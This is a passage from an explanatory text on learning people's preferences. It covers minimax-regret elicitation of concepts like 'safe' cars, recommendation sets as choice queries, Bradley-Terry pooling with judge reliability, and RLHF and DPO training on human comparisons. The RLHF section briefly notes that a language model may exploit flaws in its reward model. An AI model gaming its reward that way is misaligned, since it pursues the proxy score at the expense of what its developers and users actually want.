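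In *Online Feature Elicitation in Interactive Optimization*, Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani (2009) developed a way to learn such a definition by questioning the person who holds it. They distinguish *catalogue features*, such as engine size, which mean the same to everyone, from *subjective features*, such as "safe". They assume that each person's "safe" is some combination of catalogue features, so it is a concept in the same sense as tiramisu. Their method wouldn't work for "stylish", which may not depend on anything in the catalogue. For such features, they recommend predicting a person's opinion from other people's ratings.

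### A reward and a bonus

The model gives each car $x$ a utility, a number for how much the buyer wants it:

$$u(x)=r(x)+b\,c(x)$$

The reward $r(x)$ is the value she places on the car's catalogue features. The term $c(x)$ is 1 if the car meets her definition of "safe" and 0 if it doesn't, and $b$ is the bonus she attaches to safety. In the 2009 model, the program is given $r$ and $b$ and has to learn only her definition of "safe". *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility* (Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani, 2010) drops that assumption, so the program must also learn the bonus and how much weight she gives each catalogue feature.

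The program could ignore the word "safe" and ask only about catalogue features. But if she values airbags and good brakes mainly when a car has both, the program can't give each a separate value and add them up. It would have to ask about combinations of features, when she could have told it which cars she considers safe.

The buyer says whether she considers a particular car safe (a membership query) and which of two cars she prefers (a comparison). The 2011 model did not use membership queries, which were judged too demanding for a crowd, but Boutilier and colleagues consider them natural here. The buyer can often say whether a car seems safe to her even when she cannot list her criteria.

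### Recommending a car before the definition is known

Suppose two cars are for sale, and two definitions of "safe" fit everything the buyer has said so far. Car A has a reward of 10 and is safe only under definition 1. Car B has a reward of 7 and is safe under both. The bonus is 5.

| | Utility under definition 1 | Utility under definition 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 15 | 10 | 2 |
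| Car B | 12 | 12 | 3 |

*Regret* is the utility she loses by getting the recommended car instead of the best one for her. Car A costs her 2 if she holds definition 2, and car B costs her 3 if she holds definition 1. *Minimax regret* is the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is A. In general,

$$x^*=\arg\min_x\ \max_{w\in W,\;c\in V}\ \max_{x'}\ \big[u(x';w,c)-u(x;w,c)\big]$$

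where $W$ contains every set of weights, including the bonus, that fits her answers so far, and $V$ contains every definition that fits them.

A Bayesian program would maximise expected utility instead. If definition 1 has probability $q$, car A is worth $10+5q$ on average and car B is worth 12, so B is better when $q$ is below 0.4. Minimax regret picks A even if $q$ is 0.01, because it uses the set of possible definitions but not their probabilities.

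That is useful when nobody has any idea of the probabilities. It also guarantees that the buyer will lose no more than a certain amount, here 2, and the program can stop asking questions once the guarantee is good enough. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) explain in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* that Bayesian methods can use prior information and allow for mistaken answers, but the calculations can be slow and a good prior may be hard or impossible to get.

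Minimax regret works poorly when answers contain mistakes, because each answer permanently rules out definitions. Suppose the buyer holds definition 1 but carelessly says that A isn't safe. The program discards definition 1, recommends B and calculates a maximum regret of zero, when her real loss is 3. A Bayesian program that starts with $q=0.5$ and assumes a one-in-ten chance that any answer is wrong would also recommend B, but it would keep definition 1 at a probability of 0.1, and later answers could still raise that probability.

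Adding a car that the rule doesn't recommend can also change which car it does recommend. Suppose a new car C has a reward of 9 and is safe only under definition 2. Its utility is 14 under definition 2 and 9 otherwise. The largest regret is now 4 for A, 3 for B and 6 for C, so the program switches from A to B. Under expected utility, a third car can't reverse the order of the first two.

### Why the program shouldn't finish one topic before starting the other

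Finding out exactly what the buyer means by "safe" before asking how much she cares about it can waste questions. In the example, the definition matters only if the bonus is more than 3. With a smaller bonus, A is the better car under both definitions. Boutilier and colleagues give the case of a buyer whose definition requires side airbags. If no car in her price range has them, the program doesn't need the rest of the definition.

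Measuring the bonus before learning the definition can be just as wasteful. Under definition 1 both cars are safe, so A is better by 3 whatever the size of the bonus. Without some idea of the definition, the program also can't calculate how much regret remains, so it can't determine when it has asked enough questions.

A comparison can't be cleanly assigned to either topic anyway. If the buyer prefers B to A, she may like B's catalogue features more or she may want the bonus for safety. The 2010 program therefore records what her answer would imply in each case:

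- If both cars are safe, or neither is, then $r(B)>r(A)$.
- If only B is safe, then $r(B)+b>r(A)$.
- If only A is safe, then $r(B)>r(A)+b$.

The program could instead ask straight away whether each car is safe. That removes the ambiguity but turns one question into three.

The *interleaved* strategy chooses the next question by splitting the current maximum regret into a part due to reward and a part due to the concept. In the example, the program recommends A, and in the worst case the buyer holds definition 2 and would be better off with B. B's reward is 3 lower but it gets the bonus of 5, so the regret of 2 consists of $-3$ from reward and $+5$ from the concept. The concept contributes more, so the program asks whether A is safe, and either answer settles which car to buy. If reward had contributed more, the program would have asked which of the two cars she prefers. Both are *current-solution*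 questions, which concern the car the program would recommend now or the one that would beat it in the worst case.

### Experiments with simulated buyers

The 2009 experiments compared current-solution questions with *halving*, a method adapted from research on learning concepts exactly. In halving, the program asks the buyer about random products until she says that one satisfies her concept, then varies that product's features one at a time to find out which ones matter. In these experiments the program knew the reward and the bonus, the products had 30 yes/no features, and each definition drew on a pool of ten.

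Boutilier and colleagues counted the questions needed to bring regret down to a target. (The graph labels the target as an 80% reduction in regret, while the text describes it as a reduction to 80% of the original level.) With a bonus equal to 5% of the highest possible reward, the current-solution strategy needed about five questions and halving needed nearly 30. With a bonus of 50%, they needed about 25 and more than 60. A larger bonus requires more questions because a mistake about the definition then loses more reward.

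Halving was slow mainly because it had to find its first positive example by luck. A definition with five conditions accepts only one in 32 random combinations of features. When the buyer supplied an example at the start, halving eliminated regret in ten questions. Without one, it took 100 questions to reduce regret from over 35 to 5.

In the 2010 experiments, the program had to learn the weights as well. The first set had 20 yes/no features, about 2,100 available products and definitions drawn from five of the features. The program started with only a range for each feature's weight, half as wide as the full possible range, and a range of 0 to 10 for the bonus. A second, harder set used definitions drawn from ten features.

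| | Definitions from 5 features | Definitions from 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated buyers | 30 | 50 |
| Average number of conditions | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Maximum regret at the start, as a share of the best alternative's utility | About 60% | About 55% |
| Progress of the interleaved strategy | Half the regret gone after about 12 questions | One sixth of the regret left after 100 questions |

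These figures describe the worst case, and the buyers' real losses were much smaller. In the easier set, the real loss after ten questions was about 3% of the initial regret. The interleaved strategy found the best product after about 35 questions on average, though proving that no other product was better could take much longer.

The evidence for interleaving is weak. In the easier set, it did only slightly better than a strategy that asked a concept question whenever the concept contributed to the regret, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the harder set, strategies that used halving, even those that interleaved the two topics, did significantly worse than strategies that used current-solution questions. So asking about products the program might recommend seems to matter more than mixing the topics.

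Asking three questions with every comparison also did badly, although Boutilier and colleagues point out that answering three questions about the same two products may take less effort than answering three unrelated ones. A more elaborate method looked for the question that would guarantee the largest drop in regret. It did worse than the interleaved strategy and took about 60 seconds to choose each question, compared with half a second.

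The simulated buyers had fixed definitions and never made mistakes, but real buyers may not have a settled definition to discover. Viappiani and Boutilier acknowledge evidence from behavioural economics that people often construct their preferences while deciding. Someone who has never thought about roll bars might add them to her idea of safety because one of the program's questions was about a car that has them.

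### When the best recommendations are also the best question

The program can show the buyer both cars instead of recommending only one. She will pick A if she holds definition 1 and B if she holds definition 2, so she has nothing to regret, and the program learns from her choice which definition she holds. The two cars are a set of recommendations and also a *choice query*, a question asking which option in a set she likes best.

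It would be natural to expect a conflict between these purposes, because the most informative options to compare might not be ones that anybody wants to buy. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, showed that under fairly general conditions there is no conflict. Let $w$ stand for everything the program doesn't know about her utility, which can include her definition of "safe". The value of a set $S$ as recommendations is the expected utility of whatever she picks from it:

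$$\text{EUS}(S)=\sum_w P(w)\max_{x\in S}u(x;w)$$

The value of the same set as a question is the expected utility of the best single recommendation after she has answered:

$$\text{EPU}(S)=\sum_{x\in S}P(\text{picks }x)\,\max_y\,E\big[u(y;w)\mid\text{picks }x\big]$$

Subtracting the expected utility of the best recommendation available now gives the value of information of the question.

The proof starts from any choice query $S$. For each answer she could give, find the option that the program would then recommend, and collect these options into a new set $T(S)$. If the program shows her $T(S)$ straight away, she can pick the option it would have recommended or one that she likes better, so $\text{EUS}(T(S))\ge\text{EPU}(S)$. Any set is also worth at least as much as a question as it is as recommendations, because the program can always recommend the option she picked. If $S^*$ is the best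 set of recommendations of a given size, then

$$\text{EPU}(S)\le\text{EUS}(T(S))\le\text{EUS}(S^*)\le\text{EPU}(S^*)$$

and no other question of that size can be worth more than $S^*$.

The 2020 paper illustrates this with a four-laptop example from earlier work by Price and Messinger. A customer is equally likely to be a video editor who cares only about speed or a traveller who cares only about battery life.

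| Laptop | Battery life | Speed | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.525 |

Laptops 2 and 3 have the highest expected utility individually, but a customer who chooses between them gets a utility of only 0.6. Either kind of customer gets 1 when choosing between laptops 1 and 4. All the pairs are equally good as questions, because the customer's choice always reveals which kind of customer they are. The best pair to recommend is also one of the best questions, but a pair can be a good question without being a good recommendation.

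So far we have assumed that the customer always picks the better option. The result also holds if she picks each worse option with the same small probability, as long as the program is allowed to show fewer options than the maximum. If she picks the wrong laptop one time in ten, laptops 1 and 4 are worth 0.905 both as recommendations and as a question.

It holds only approximately if mistakes are more common between similar options, as they were for the judges in Barnett and colleagues' simulations. With rationality $\beta$ and a difference in utility of $d$, a customer choosing between two options loses $d/(1+e^{\beta d})$ on average. This loss is at most about $0.279/\beta$, because the customer rarely makes a mistake when $d$ is large and loses little by one when $d$ is small. Viappiani and Boutilier use this limit to prove that the best pair of recommendations is worth at most $0.279/\beta$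 less than the best two-option question.

How reassuring this limit is depends on how much a question can gain. In another of their examples, the utilities lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 1, so the answers are very noisy. The best question raises expected utility by 0.020, while the best pair of recommendations, used as a question, raises it by 0.005. The difference of 0.015 is well below the limit, but it is three quarters of the possible gain. With $\beta=10$, the best pair of recommendations ties for best question.

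*Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) gives a matching result for minimax regret, which requires error-free answers. Both results look only one question ahead, so they don't identify the best first question in a long series. They also cover only choice queries, not membership queries such as "Is this car safe?"

The link makes good questions much quicker to find. With 506 options, an exact search took two weeks to find the best choice query and two days to find the best set of recommendations. Starting from some set $S$ and repeatedly replacing it with $T(S)$ until it stopped improving took 0.05 seconds, although this method can stop at a set that isn't the best.

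### What a crowd can add

None of these experiments involved a crowd, but a Bayesian program could use one to build its prior over definitions. Suppose a survey finds that 30% of car buyers hold definition 1 and 70% hold definition 2. If the new buyer resembles the people in the survey, $q$ is 0.3 and the program should recommend B, which is worth 12 on average compared with 11.5 for A. Minimax regret would still pick A, because both definitions are still possible.

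More answers about tiramisu would bring the program closer to the definition it needs there, but a bigger survey wouldn't bring it closer to this buyer's own definition. It would only measure the 30% more precisely. One answer from the buyer would help more. If she says that A is safe, and such answers are right 95% of the time, $q$ rises from 0.3 to 0.89.

The survey also helps the program decide whether to ask. When $q$ is 0.3, a reliable answer about A raises the expected utility of the recommendation from 12 to 12.9. If only 2% of buyers held definition 1, the same answer would add 0.06, which may not be worth her time.

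The program could also start by showing her a car that most people in a crowd consider safe. She might well agree, and the 2009 experiments showed how much a single positive example can help. Other people's definitions could suggest which features to ask about. But the program should treat those definitions as likely, but not as the only possibilities. If it excludes every definition that nobody in the survey gave, a buyer with unusual ideas about safety will never be able to convey them.

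The buyer has to say for herself what she would give up for a safe car, because someone who shares her definition exactly may still choose a different car. If two buyers both hold definition 2, the one with a bonus of 5 should take car B, and the one with a bonus of 2 should take car A.

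## Pooling comparisons from many people into one ranking

The car buyer could set her own trade-offs because she was choosing for herself. A café with room for only three desserts on its menu needs one ranking for all its customers. The usual methods assume that each dessert has a single *reward*, a score for how good it is, and that judges differ only in how closely their answers follow that score. These methods therefore treat a customer with unusual tastes as a poor judge.

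### Why ask for comparisons

People use rating scales differently, so scores out of ten could mislead the café. Suppose a generous judge would give tiramisu 9 and cheesecake 7, while a strict judge would give them 6 and 4. If the generous judge tastes only the cheesecake and the strict judge only the tiramisu, cheesecake scores higher, 7 to 6, even though both judges prefer tiramisu. This can't happen if each judge tastes both desserts and says which is better.

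Comparing may also be less work. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, say that comparisons are often easier to give than calibrated scores, though they don't test this. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, say that people often find it much easier to choose between two chatbot answers than to write an ideal one. But a comparison carries at most one bit of information, and it doesn't show whether either dessert is worth serving.

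### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard way to turn comparisons into rewards is a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The probability that a judge picks option A over option B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The odds of picking A over B are $e^{r_A-r_B}$, so odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If judges pick tiramisu over cheesecake three times in four, the odds are 3. If they pick cheesecake over trifle two times in three, the odds are 2. The model then predicts odds of 6 for tiramisu over trifle, a probability of 86%, even if nobody has compared those two. A crowd can therefore rank thousands of options after comparing a small fraction of the pairs, as long as chains of comparisons link all the options. But the model can't describe a crowd that prefers tiramisu to cheesecake,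 cheesecake to trifle and trifle to tiramisu.

The usual *maximum-likelihood* fit uses the rewards that make the observed answers most probable. With these rewards, each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number. An option that has won every comparison has no finite estimate, because raising its reward always improves the fit.

### Two ways to add reliability

Plain Bradley-Terry treats all judges alike. In 2013 Chen, Bennett, Collins-Thompson and Horvitz proposed Crowd-BT, in which judge $s$ gives the Bradley-Terry answer with probability $q_s$ and the reverse of it otherwise:

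$$P(A\text{ beats }B\mid s)=q_s\,\sigma(r_A-r_B)+(1-q_s)\,\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. A judge with $q_s=\tfrac12$ is guessing.

The other approach multiplies the gap by the judge's rationality $\beta_s$, as in Barnett and colleagues' restaurant simulations:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B\mid s)=\sigma\big(\beta_s(r_A-r_B)\big)$$

Rationality can now be negative, for a judge who tends to pick the worse option. The table shows how often each kind of judge picks the better one:

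| Judge | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 2 | Gap of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality 1 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| Rationality 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Rationality 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rationality −1 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| Crowd-BT, reliability 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The Crowd-BT judge is right at most 80% of the time, however obvious the answer, so this model suits someone who misreads one question in five. The judge with rationality 0.25 has trouble telling similar options apart but does well when the gap in quality is large enough. The two models are hard to distinguish when all the options are close in quality.

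A judge's rationality $\beta$ also determines how much their vote counts when votes are pooled. If two desserts differ by a known gap $d$ and only the direction is uncertain, a judge's accuracy is $p=\sigma(\beta d)$, so their vote has a log-odds weight of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta d$. For example, if the gap is 2, a judge with rationality 1 picks tiramisu and two judges with rationality 0.25 pick cheesecake, then the log-odds that tiramisu is better are $2\times(1-0.25-0.25)=1$, a probability of 0.73.

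### Fixing the scale and the direction

As with the judges in Barnett and colleagues' simulations, the answers determine only the product of a judge's rationality and the reward gap between two options. Multiplying every reward by a nonzero number and dividing every rationality by it therefore changes no probability, but a negative number reverses the ranking. For example, a judge who picks tiramisu over cheesecake 62% of the time could have rationality 0.25 if tiramisu is better by 2, or rationality −0.25 if cheesecake is better by 2. Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the probabilities unchanged.

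The modeller therefore has to choose a convention. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) centres the rewards on zero and rescales them to a root-mean-square of 1. Hosseini and colleagues instead set the largest rationality, ignoring its sign, to 1. A rationality of 1 has meaning only under such a convention. An annotator with a rationality of 1 still picks the worse of two options 12% of the time when the rewards differ by 2, although Shejole and colleagues describe such an annotator as perfect.

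The scale can be chosen for convenience, but the direction has to be right. As in Dawid and Skene's model, there is a mirror solution. Crowd-BT has one too, since replacing every $q_s$ by $1-q_s$ and reversing the rewards leaves the probabilities unchanged. The usual remedy is to start every judge's rationality at the same positive value, which amounts to assuming that the honest judges outweigh the reversed ones. Shejole and colleagues use 0.8. They report identical performance when the starting value has the opposite sign, but that start leads to the reversed ranking, so some further step must have corrected the direction.

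### One best estimate or a full belief

These methods can estimate the rewards and the judges' rationality with quite different levels of confidence. Suppose the rewards are known, and a new judge has answered three comparisons correctly, each between options whose rewards differ by 1. How likely is this judge to be right about two options whose rewards differ by 4?

| Method | Estimate of rationality | Predicted chance of a right answer |
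|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | Infinite | 100% |
| Best single estimate with a prior | 0.88 | 97% |
| Average over every possible rationality | A whole distribution | 84% |

The last two rows use a bell-shaped prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but only the last is a full Bayesian treatment. Its prediction is lower because it allows for the chance that the judge was guessing and got lucky.

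Shejole and colleagues use the middle method, with this prior for rationality and a mild penalty that pulls rewards towards zero. A full Bayesian version would need a prior that favours positive rationality, because with their symmetric priors it would split the probability evenly between each ranking and its reverse, as the Beta(2,2) prior did with the labels.

### How the fitting works

Shejole and colleagues' algorithm, BoRaEM, uses expectation-maximisation. In Dawid and Skene's method the hidden quantities were the true labels. Here there is one artificial quantity per comparison, known as a Pólya-Gamma variable, which turns the awkward logistic formula into a least-squares problem. The algorithm goes through these steps:

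1. Set every reward to 0 and every judge's rationality to 0.8.
2. For each comparison $i$, multiply the judge's rationality by the current reward gap to get $\eta_i$, and calculate $\kappa_i=\tanh(\eta_i/2)/(2\eta_i)$. This is 1/4 when the two options look equal and shrinks as the comparison becomes more one-sided.
3. Holding the $\kappa_i$ fixed, alternate between updating the judges' rationality and updating the rewards.
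4. Recentre and rescale the rewards, adjust rationality to match, and return to step 2 until the fit stops improving.

The update for a judge's rationality is

$$\beta_s=\frac{\tfrac12\sum_i d_i}{\sum_i\kappa_i d_i^2+1}$$

where the sums cover that judge's comparisons, and $d_i$ is the reward of the option the judge chose minus the reward of the other. It is negative when the judge went against the current ranking. The 1 in the denominator comes from the prior. A judge who agrees with the ranking on three of four comparisons, each with a gap of 1, ends up with a rationality of 0.51 if the rewards stay fixed. One who agrees on 30 of 40 ends up at 0.97. Without the prior, both would get 1.10.

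The reward update is a weighted average. Each win gives an option a target somewhat above its opponent's reward, and each loss gives it a target somewhat below. A comparison's weight is $\beta_s^2\kappa_i$, so a judge with zero rationality has no effect. If a judge's rationality is negative, the update treats their wins as losses and their losses as wins.

Shejole and colleagues prove that the likelihood never falls from one round to the next, and that under certain conditions each round comes close to the best available update. Those conditions are so restrictive that the case for the algorithm rests on its experiments. Every reward must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, which means that even a judge with rationality 1 picks the better option at most 55% of the time. The proof also requires more comparisons than the number of judges times the number of options, and assumes that no judge's comparisons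 form a loop. Without loops, a judge's comparisons cover fewer distinct pairs than there are options, so both requirements can be met only if judges repeat pairs.

### When modelling reliability pays

In the larger of the two real datasets, 4,091 judges decided which of two people in photographs was older. They made 250,249 comparisons among 9,150 faces, which cover at most 0.6% of the possible pairs. In the smaller dataset, 624 judges decided which of two passages was harder to read, making 11,763 comparisons among 472 passages. Accuracy here is the share of pairs that the final ranking puts in the right order, according to the people's actual ages or the passages' standard reading levels.

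| Method | Accuracy on faces | Accuracy on passages | Running time on faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% | 0.9 s |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% | 138 s |
| Rationality model, fitted by gradient descent | 79.20% | 69.53% | 83 s |
| Rationality model, fitted by BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% | 6.6 s |

On the face dataset, estimating the rationality of thousands of judges corrected about two pairs in a thousand. Few bad judges were left because the people who built the dataset had already removed those who failed gold questions with large age gaps. The gradient-descent version, which Jin and three colleagues published in 2020, uses the same formula as BoRaEM, and the two are practically tied, but BoRaEM is faster.

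Modelling reliability helped more with the passages, by 1.5 to 2 points, and Crowd-BT did best. Each passage appeared in about 50 comparisons and each face in about 55, so the amount of evidence per item doesn't explain the larger gain. The reading judges probably varied more in reliability, since the original study mentions no filtering. Crowd-BT beat BoRaEM by less than half a point on one small dataset, which is too little to show that its formula describes judges better.

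Shejole and colleagues then added artificial spammers to the face data until they made up 44% of all judges. The spammers answered at random, always chose the same side of the screen, or gave reversed answers, and a further test mixed all three kinds. As the share of spammers grew, plain Bradley-Terry lost a lot of accuracy, while the rationality models held up best, followed by Crowd-BT.

The Bradley-Terry formula shows why the kind of spammer matters. Suppose honest judges have rationality 1, the gap between two options is 2, and spammers give four of every nine answers (44.4%). The better option wins 71% of the comparisons if the spammers guess, but only 54% if they reverse their answers. Between closely matched options, the café would need about three times as many comparisons to make up for guessers and about 80 times as many for reversers. A method that identifies reversed judges can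 flip their answers and lose almost no information.

In simulations with 100 options and 500 judges, none of them reversed, plain Bradley-Terry did better than the reliability models when comparisons were scarce. The smallest dataset had 2,000 comparisons, or four per judge, which is too few to tell whether a judge's errors came from unreliability or chance. When rationality ranged evenly from −1 to 1, plain Bradley-Terry performed poorly however many comparisons there were, because the reversed judges cancelled out the others.

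Estimating reliability is therefore most worthwhile when judges vary widely, some may be reversed, and each has answered dozens of questions. A café that has already screened its judges, or that gets only a few answers from each, can expect little benefit from it.

### Training language models on comparisons

The largest use of such pooling is probably *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a method for training language models on human judgements. After a model has learned to predict text and to imitate good answers that people wrote, judges compare pairs of its answers. In an example from Liu, Shi and Sun, someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One system answered Jacob Zuma, another Cyril Ramaphosa, and the judge preferred the second answer.

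Developers use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula. The café needed only a list of rewards, one for each dessert. A reward model is a function that takes any question $x$ and answer $y$ and returns a reward $r(x,y)$, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared. The last step adjusts the language model $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

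The first term is the average reward of the language model's answers. The second penalises the model for moving too far from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model before this step, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the language model may learn to exploit flaws in the reward model. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, making preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

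Judges' mistakes matter more here than in a ranking of desserts, because the language model then optimises whatever was learned from the comparisons. But the usual methods count every judge equally, and once the votes on a comparison are combined, a 3–2 split has the same effect as a unanimous vote.

### An early test with simulated crowds

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) weights the judges in a related setting, where a program learns to control a simulated robot from comparisons between short clips of its movements. The method combines the judges' votes on each comparison before training the reward model. To find the weights, it records each answer as +1 or −1, calculates the covariance between each pair of judges' answers, and takes the leading eigenvector of the resulting matrix.

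In the agreement argument, if errors are independent and the two answers are equally common, the covariance between judges A and B is $(2p_A-1)(2p_B-1)$, where $p$ is a judge's accuracy. The eigenvector therefore gives each judge a weight roughly proportional to $2p-1$. Three judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 get weights in the ratio 8 to 6 to 2. The best possible weights, from the log-odds rule, are in the ratio 8 to 5.0 to 1.5.

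Chhan and colleagues simulated 100 crowds of 7 judges, 100 of 11 and 100 of 15, with judges' error rates mostly between 15% and 40%. The weighted vote made fewer errors than the majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by up to 4 percentage points, and its advantage grew as the judges differed more in accuracy. The weighted vote also beat the best single judge in nearly all the crowds.

They then trained robots with the votes of two crowds of 15. In the first crowd, weighting the votes reduced errors by about 4 points. Robots trained on the weighted votes performed better on all three tasks than robots trained on majority votes, and on two tasks they came close to robots trained on perfect answers. In the second crowd, weighted and majority votes were about equally accurate, and the robots' performance differed less. These results are averages over ten runs, excluding the best two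 and worst two, so they understate how much the runs varied.

The method needs every judge to answer every question, which uses a crowd inefficiently. Collecting fifteen answers to one comparison takes as many judgements as collecting one answer to each of fifteen comparisons, and Bradley-Terry works just as well with the second kind of data.

### Judges who never see the same question

Hosseini and colleagues' method, TriTrust-PBRL, worked in experiments where no two judges compared the same pair. It learns a rationality for each judge, which they call trust, along with a neural network that predicts rewards. Because all the judges' answers train the same network, one judge's comparisons affect the predicted rewards for clips that only other judges have seen. The paper's proof that the answers determine the rewards, up to scale and direction, requires judges to share some comparisons, so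 it doesn't cover these experiments.

Getting the direction right turned out to depend on how training starts. The judges were again simulated, in groups of four, with 200 runs for each group. The table shows how often the learned rewards pointed the right way:

| Judges | Large random rewards at the start | Zero rewards at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 36% | 100% |
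| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 62.5% | 0% |

When all rewards start at zero and all judges are equally trusted, the first training step follows the larger group of judges. Judges who agree with the emerging ranking then gain trust and pull it further in the same direction. If rewards instead start at large random values, they imply a ranking before anyone has answered, and the judges who happen to agree with it gain trust first.

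In tests of every possible mixture of ten judges, starting from zero succeeded in about 99% of runs where reliable judges outnumbered reversed ones, who are consistently wrong. Guessers mattered much less because their answers don't consistently favor either option. Reliable judges therefore don't have to be a majority of the whole crowd.

Hosseini and colleagues also trained simulated robots using answers from three reliable judges and one whose answers were always reversed. On a task of sweeping an object into a hole, their method succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for training on the true reward. RIME, a method that filters out individual answers that look wrong, reached about half their method's success rate, and two other methods stayed near zero. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that RIME wasn't designed for a consistently reversed judge. When the fourth judge guessed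 instead, every method learned something and the gaps between them were smaller.

A reversed judge could be more useful than a guesser. With 500 comparisons from two reliable judges, two guessers and one reversed judge, a walking robot scored 533, compared with 263 when a third guesser replaced the reversed judge. The reversed judge helped in three of the four matched pairs like this one, though the difference had closed by 3,000 comparisons.

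They also tried the Crowd-BT formula with the same kind of reward network. The walking robot's score levelled off at about 850, compared with 950 for the full rationality method, and later fell to about 700. But this comparison favours the rationality method, because a rationality parameter defined the simulated judges' behaviour.

### Real annotators and real language models

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, used two datasets of judgements from real people. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers by 227 annotators. HelpSteer2 has 11,824 comparisons but doesn't identify the annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of answers as if it were a separate annotator, which gave them six.

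The RGPO method applies Dawid and Skene's model with three possible labels: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. It drops comparisons it classes as ties and gives the rest more weight in training when reliable annotators agree about them. With the strength setting at 1 and equally reliable annotators, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 split gets 0.51, so close votes still have considerable influence.

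The estimated reliability of the MultiPref annotators averaged 0.646, compared with about 0.33 for guessing among three labels. Most scores fell between 0.5 and 0.8. A few were below 0.4, but Huang and colleagues traced these mainly to annotators who had labelled very few comparisons. Reversed judges, who account for the dramatic results in the simulations, don't stand out among these annotators.

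To test the effect on training, they added RGPO to three existing methods, including DPO, and trained two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on each dataset. They measured how often the trained models' answers beat those of a GPT-4 model on two automatic benchmarks. The results for the Llama-3 model with DPO on MultiPref show where the gain came from:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
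|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 35.55% | 43.70% |
| DPO without the least confident comparisons | 36.08% | 45.20% |
| RGPO without reliability-based labels | 35.77% | 42.50% |
| RGPO without agreement weights | 37.48% | 45.40% |
| Full RGPO | 38.30% | 46.60% |

Across all combinations of method, model, dataset and measure, RGPO improved 32 of 36 scores, and 15 of the improvements were statistically significant. The four declines were all with the stronger model, Qwen2.5, and were at most 1.1 points. The largest gains came with a method called SimPO. On HelpSteer2, training with SimPO had lowered Llama-3's raw AlpacaEval win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%, and RGPO brought it back only to 25.6%.

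These gains are larger than those from reliability models on the filtered face data, but they may not come from knowing which annotators to trust. RGPO classed 29% of the MultiPref comparisons and 32% of the HelpSteer2 comparisons as ties and dropped them, while simple averaging dropped 12% of each. Dropping doubtful comparisons can help by itself. On Arena-Hard, the confidence filter achieved about half of RGPO's gain. RGPO also helped on HelpSteer2, where it had no information about who gave which answer. Dropping the same number of comparisons by vote margin alone would show how much the reliability estimates add.

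## Errors that many judges share

The methods so far estimate each judge's reliability from how much the judges agree with one another, and they assume that judges err independently. When judges have all read the same blog post, or a question misleads them all in the same way, their agreement is weaker evidence than the formulas imply.

Suppose 100 judges, each right 60% of the time, split 60 to 40 in favour of eggs in tiramisu. If they err independently, 40 votes on each side cancel, and the remaining 20 give odds of $1.5^{20}$, about 3,300 to 1. Now suppose the judges form ten groups of ten, and everyone in a group gives the same answer because they use the same cookbook. The 60 votes for eggs then come from six cookbooks, and the 40 against come from four. The same vote count now gives odds of only $1.5^2=2.25$ to 1, a probability of 0.69.

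### How many independent judges a crowd is worth

Statisticians measure this loss with the *effective sample size*. Score each judge 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, let $v$ be the variance of that score, and let $r$ be the average correlation between two judges' scores. The share of $n$ judges who are wrong then has variance $\frac{v}{n}\big(1+(n-1)r\big)$. For $m$ independent judges it would be $v/m$. Setting the two equal gives

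$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits this formula to a 1965 book by the survey statistician Leslie Kish. With 100 judges and a correlation of 0.1, the crowd is equivalent to about nine independent judges. Hiring more judges cannot raise that number above $1/r$, which is ten here. In the cookbook example, one in 11 pairs of judges shares a cookbook, so the average correlation is $1/11$ and the formula gives exactly ten independent judges.

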